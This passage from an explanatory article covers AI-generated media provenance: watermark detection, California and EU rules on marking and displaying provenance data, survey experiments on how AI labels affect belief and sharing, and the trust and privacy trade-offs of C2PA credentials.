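The fault may lie in the chatbot. According to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, Gemini checks for the watermark and uses "its own reasoning" to write its reply. The second answer reads as if Gemini reasoned without checking for the watermark. The case is therefore good evidence against making reporters use the detector through a chatbot, though it reveals little about how well SynthID survives an upload. OpenAI's tool avoids this problem by reporting which signals it found. In *The latest AI news we announced in May 2026* (2026), Google promised wider access to its checks through Search,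 Chrome and other products, which will help only if people get the same answer each time they ask.

### Who has to mark, and who has to show

California and the EU have made some of these voluntary measures mandatory. Both require generators to mark their output, but only California's law directly requires platforms to read those marks, show them and leave them in place.

| Rule | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from |
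|---|---|---|---|
| California, generators | Makers of publicly accessible generative AI | Add a hidden marking; offer a free verification tool | 2 August 2026, revised 30 September |
| California, platforms | Platforms with over 2 million monthly users | Detect, show and allow inspection of provenance data; do not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 |
| EU, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative AI | Add machine-readable marks | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
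| EU, Article 50(4) | Deployers, who use an AI system | Disclose deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |

California enacted its platform rules in 2025 as AB 853. The governor signed a revision on 30 September 2026, and *AB 2713* (2026), from the legislative tracker GovBuddy, reproduces the final text. A large platform must detect provenance data in the content it distributes and let users inspect it. It must also show clearly whether that data identifies a post as AI-generated, substantially altered with AI or captured by a camera, and name the AI system or device. The platform may not, "to the extent technically feasible, knowingly strip" a digital signature or system provenance data, the law's term for provenance information that can't reasonably be linked to a particular user.

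If these rules had applied in October 2025, all eight platforms in the Post's test would probably have broken them, including YouTube, whose notice didn't name the AI system.

A company could reply that its encoder drops manifests as a side effect, so it isn't stripping them "knowingly". That defence has become harder to make since the Post and later auditors published their results. It would also be hard to claim that preserving credentials isn't feasible, because C2PA's standard sets out how a platform can sign a new manifest for a compressed copy. Still, a company's lawyers could argue over both qualifiers.

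The original ban covered content "uploaded or distributed" on a platform, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*. The 2026 revision closed one gap by also covering content that users download and may then post elsewhere, according to the California Assembly's analysis of *AB 2713* (2026).

The law may also revive the complaint that photographers made about Meta's "Made with AI" label in 2024. Platforms must identify content that AI has "substantially altered", but the act's definitions don't specify how much alteration is substantial. They list minor modifications that don't trigger the generators' marking duty, such as cropping, sharpening and changes in brightness, but the list doesn't include removing a blemish with a generative tool.

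The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of non-compliance counts as a separate violation, according to the text of a companion law, SB 1000, published by CalMatters (2026). The wording seems to leave open whether a court could also count each stripped file separately. At one violation a day, a full year would cost a platform about $1.8 million, which Meta or Google could easily absorb, but counting each file as well could make the total ruinous.

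### Why the EU rules mostly miss the platforms

The EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to mark the systems' output. It requires deployers, the people or organisations that use those systems under their own authority, to disclose deepfakes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) came out on 20 July, less than two weeks before these duties began to apply. Late amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave providers of generators already on the market four more months, until 2 December 2026, to add their marks.

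A platform that only distributes other people's AI content is not a deployer, because it has no authority over the system that made it. The law firm Covington highlighted this point in the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, which encouraged platforms to preserve machine-readable marks but did not require them to.

Under Article 50, the platforms could have treated the Post's clip as they did. OpenAI had marked the file, and the platforms had no duty to read the mark. If the clip counted as a deepfake, the Post would have had to tell viewers it was AI-generated, because it used Sora in its professional work. An ordinary user who posted the same clip for fun would have had no such duty, because the act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the ways that very large platforms can reduce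 systemic risks, but it lets them choose other measures.

Article 50 is likely to do more for the quality of the markings. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for generators commit to making their marks as hard to remove as they can, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The law firm PLMJ lists signed metadata and an invisible watermark among the code's methods, and notes that fingerprinting and logging are not enough on their own. The only marking Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Meta AI's picture was an unsigned metadata field, which looks weak by that standard.

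The EU also has stronger enforcement powers over AI generators than California has over platforms. When one company makes both the model and the product built on it, as OpenAI and Google do, the EU's AI Office can enforce its decisions with daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

Neither law does much about a file that has lost its markings before anyone uploads it. California's law requires platforms to detect provenance data that is present, but not to work out whether an unmarked video is synthetic. A platform could therefore comply fully and still show a lot of AI content without a label.

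### What viewers do with a label

Labels are useful only if they change what people believe or do. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two survey experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some saw no label, and the rest saw one of several labels below the image.

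Every label reduced belief in the post's claims, but the effects were modest. In the first experiment, a plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile of belief to the 44th. In the second, a label that combined the AI notice with a warning that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, which would move the same viewer to about the 37th percentile.

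The plain AI label barely changed whether people said they would share the post. The estimated reductions were 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations, neither distinguishable from zero. In the first experiment, labels that called the image "manipulated" or "false" did reduce intended sharing. People share posts because they are funny or striking as well as because they believe them, and they may still find a picture funny after learning that AI made it. A label that informs viewers without discouraging sharing is arguably ideal for harmless AI art, but for a fake video of a bombed city, a platform would need a stronger warning or would have to limit the post's spread.

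These results probably overstate a label's effect in a real feed. Participants looked at a single post, and some still said they hadn't noticed the label at first. The researchers also measured what people said they would share, not what they shared. But many Americans knew little about generative AI in 2023, and viewers may understand the labels better now.

Wittenberg and colleagues also raise the possibility that labelling some fakes makes the unlabelled ones more believable. Their experiments did not test this, and the earlier research they cite is mixed. Either way, a missing label is weak evidence that a post is not AI-generated if the platform leaves most AI-generated posts unlabelled. If 20% of posts are AI-generated and a platform labels a third of those (roughly the share of deepfakes with labels in the September 2026 feed sample), about 14% of the unlabelled posts would still be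 AI-generated. If the platform labelled 90%, the figure would drop to just over 2%, and a missing label would be fairly reassuring.

### Credentials on real photographs

Credentials can also help people trust genuine pictures. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 6,114 people in the US, Britain and Norway. Each participant judged six news article previews, either without C2PA provenance labels or with labels at one of three levels of detail. The labels made the images seem more transparent and credible and increased trust in the news source.

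The best argument for preserving credentials as well as reading them is that a newspaper may want readers to inspect where its photograph came from. Readers can do that only if the credential stays with the photograph or remains retrievable after the upload.

Higher trust is a benefit only when the source deserves it. The participants judged major news organisations, but a dishonest publisher with a valid certificate could also gain trust if readers take the label as a mark of truth. A security analysis published in 2026 found that C2PA's specifications do not meet their own goals.

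Preserving credentials can also threaten privacy. A credential can record who took a picture, when and with what device, which could endanger someone photographing a protest or a war crime. Under California's SB 1000, a generator's verification tool may display personal information only if the person concerned has agreed to include it, after being warned that it "cannot be retracted from copies already in circulation".

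California's law tries to separate personal information from other provenance data. Platforms don't have to keep, display or offer personal information for download, and the ban on stripping covers only system provenance data and digital signatures. This works well for a Sora clip, whose signature belongs to OpenAI, but less well for a photographer who signs with a personal certificate. The act defines a digital signature as something that identifies "the user or entity", and its exemption for personal information applies to the duties to detect and show, not to the ban on stripping. Read literally, the law could oblige a platform to keep a signature that names the photographer. Photographers can avoid this by leaving credentials off their pictures, but they then lose the extra trust that Trattner and colleagues measured.
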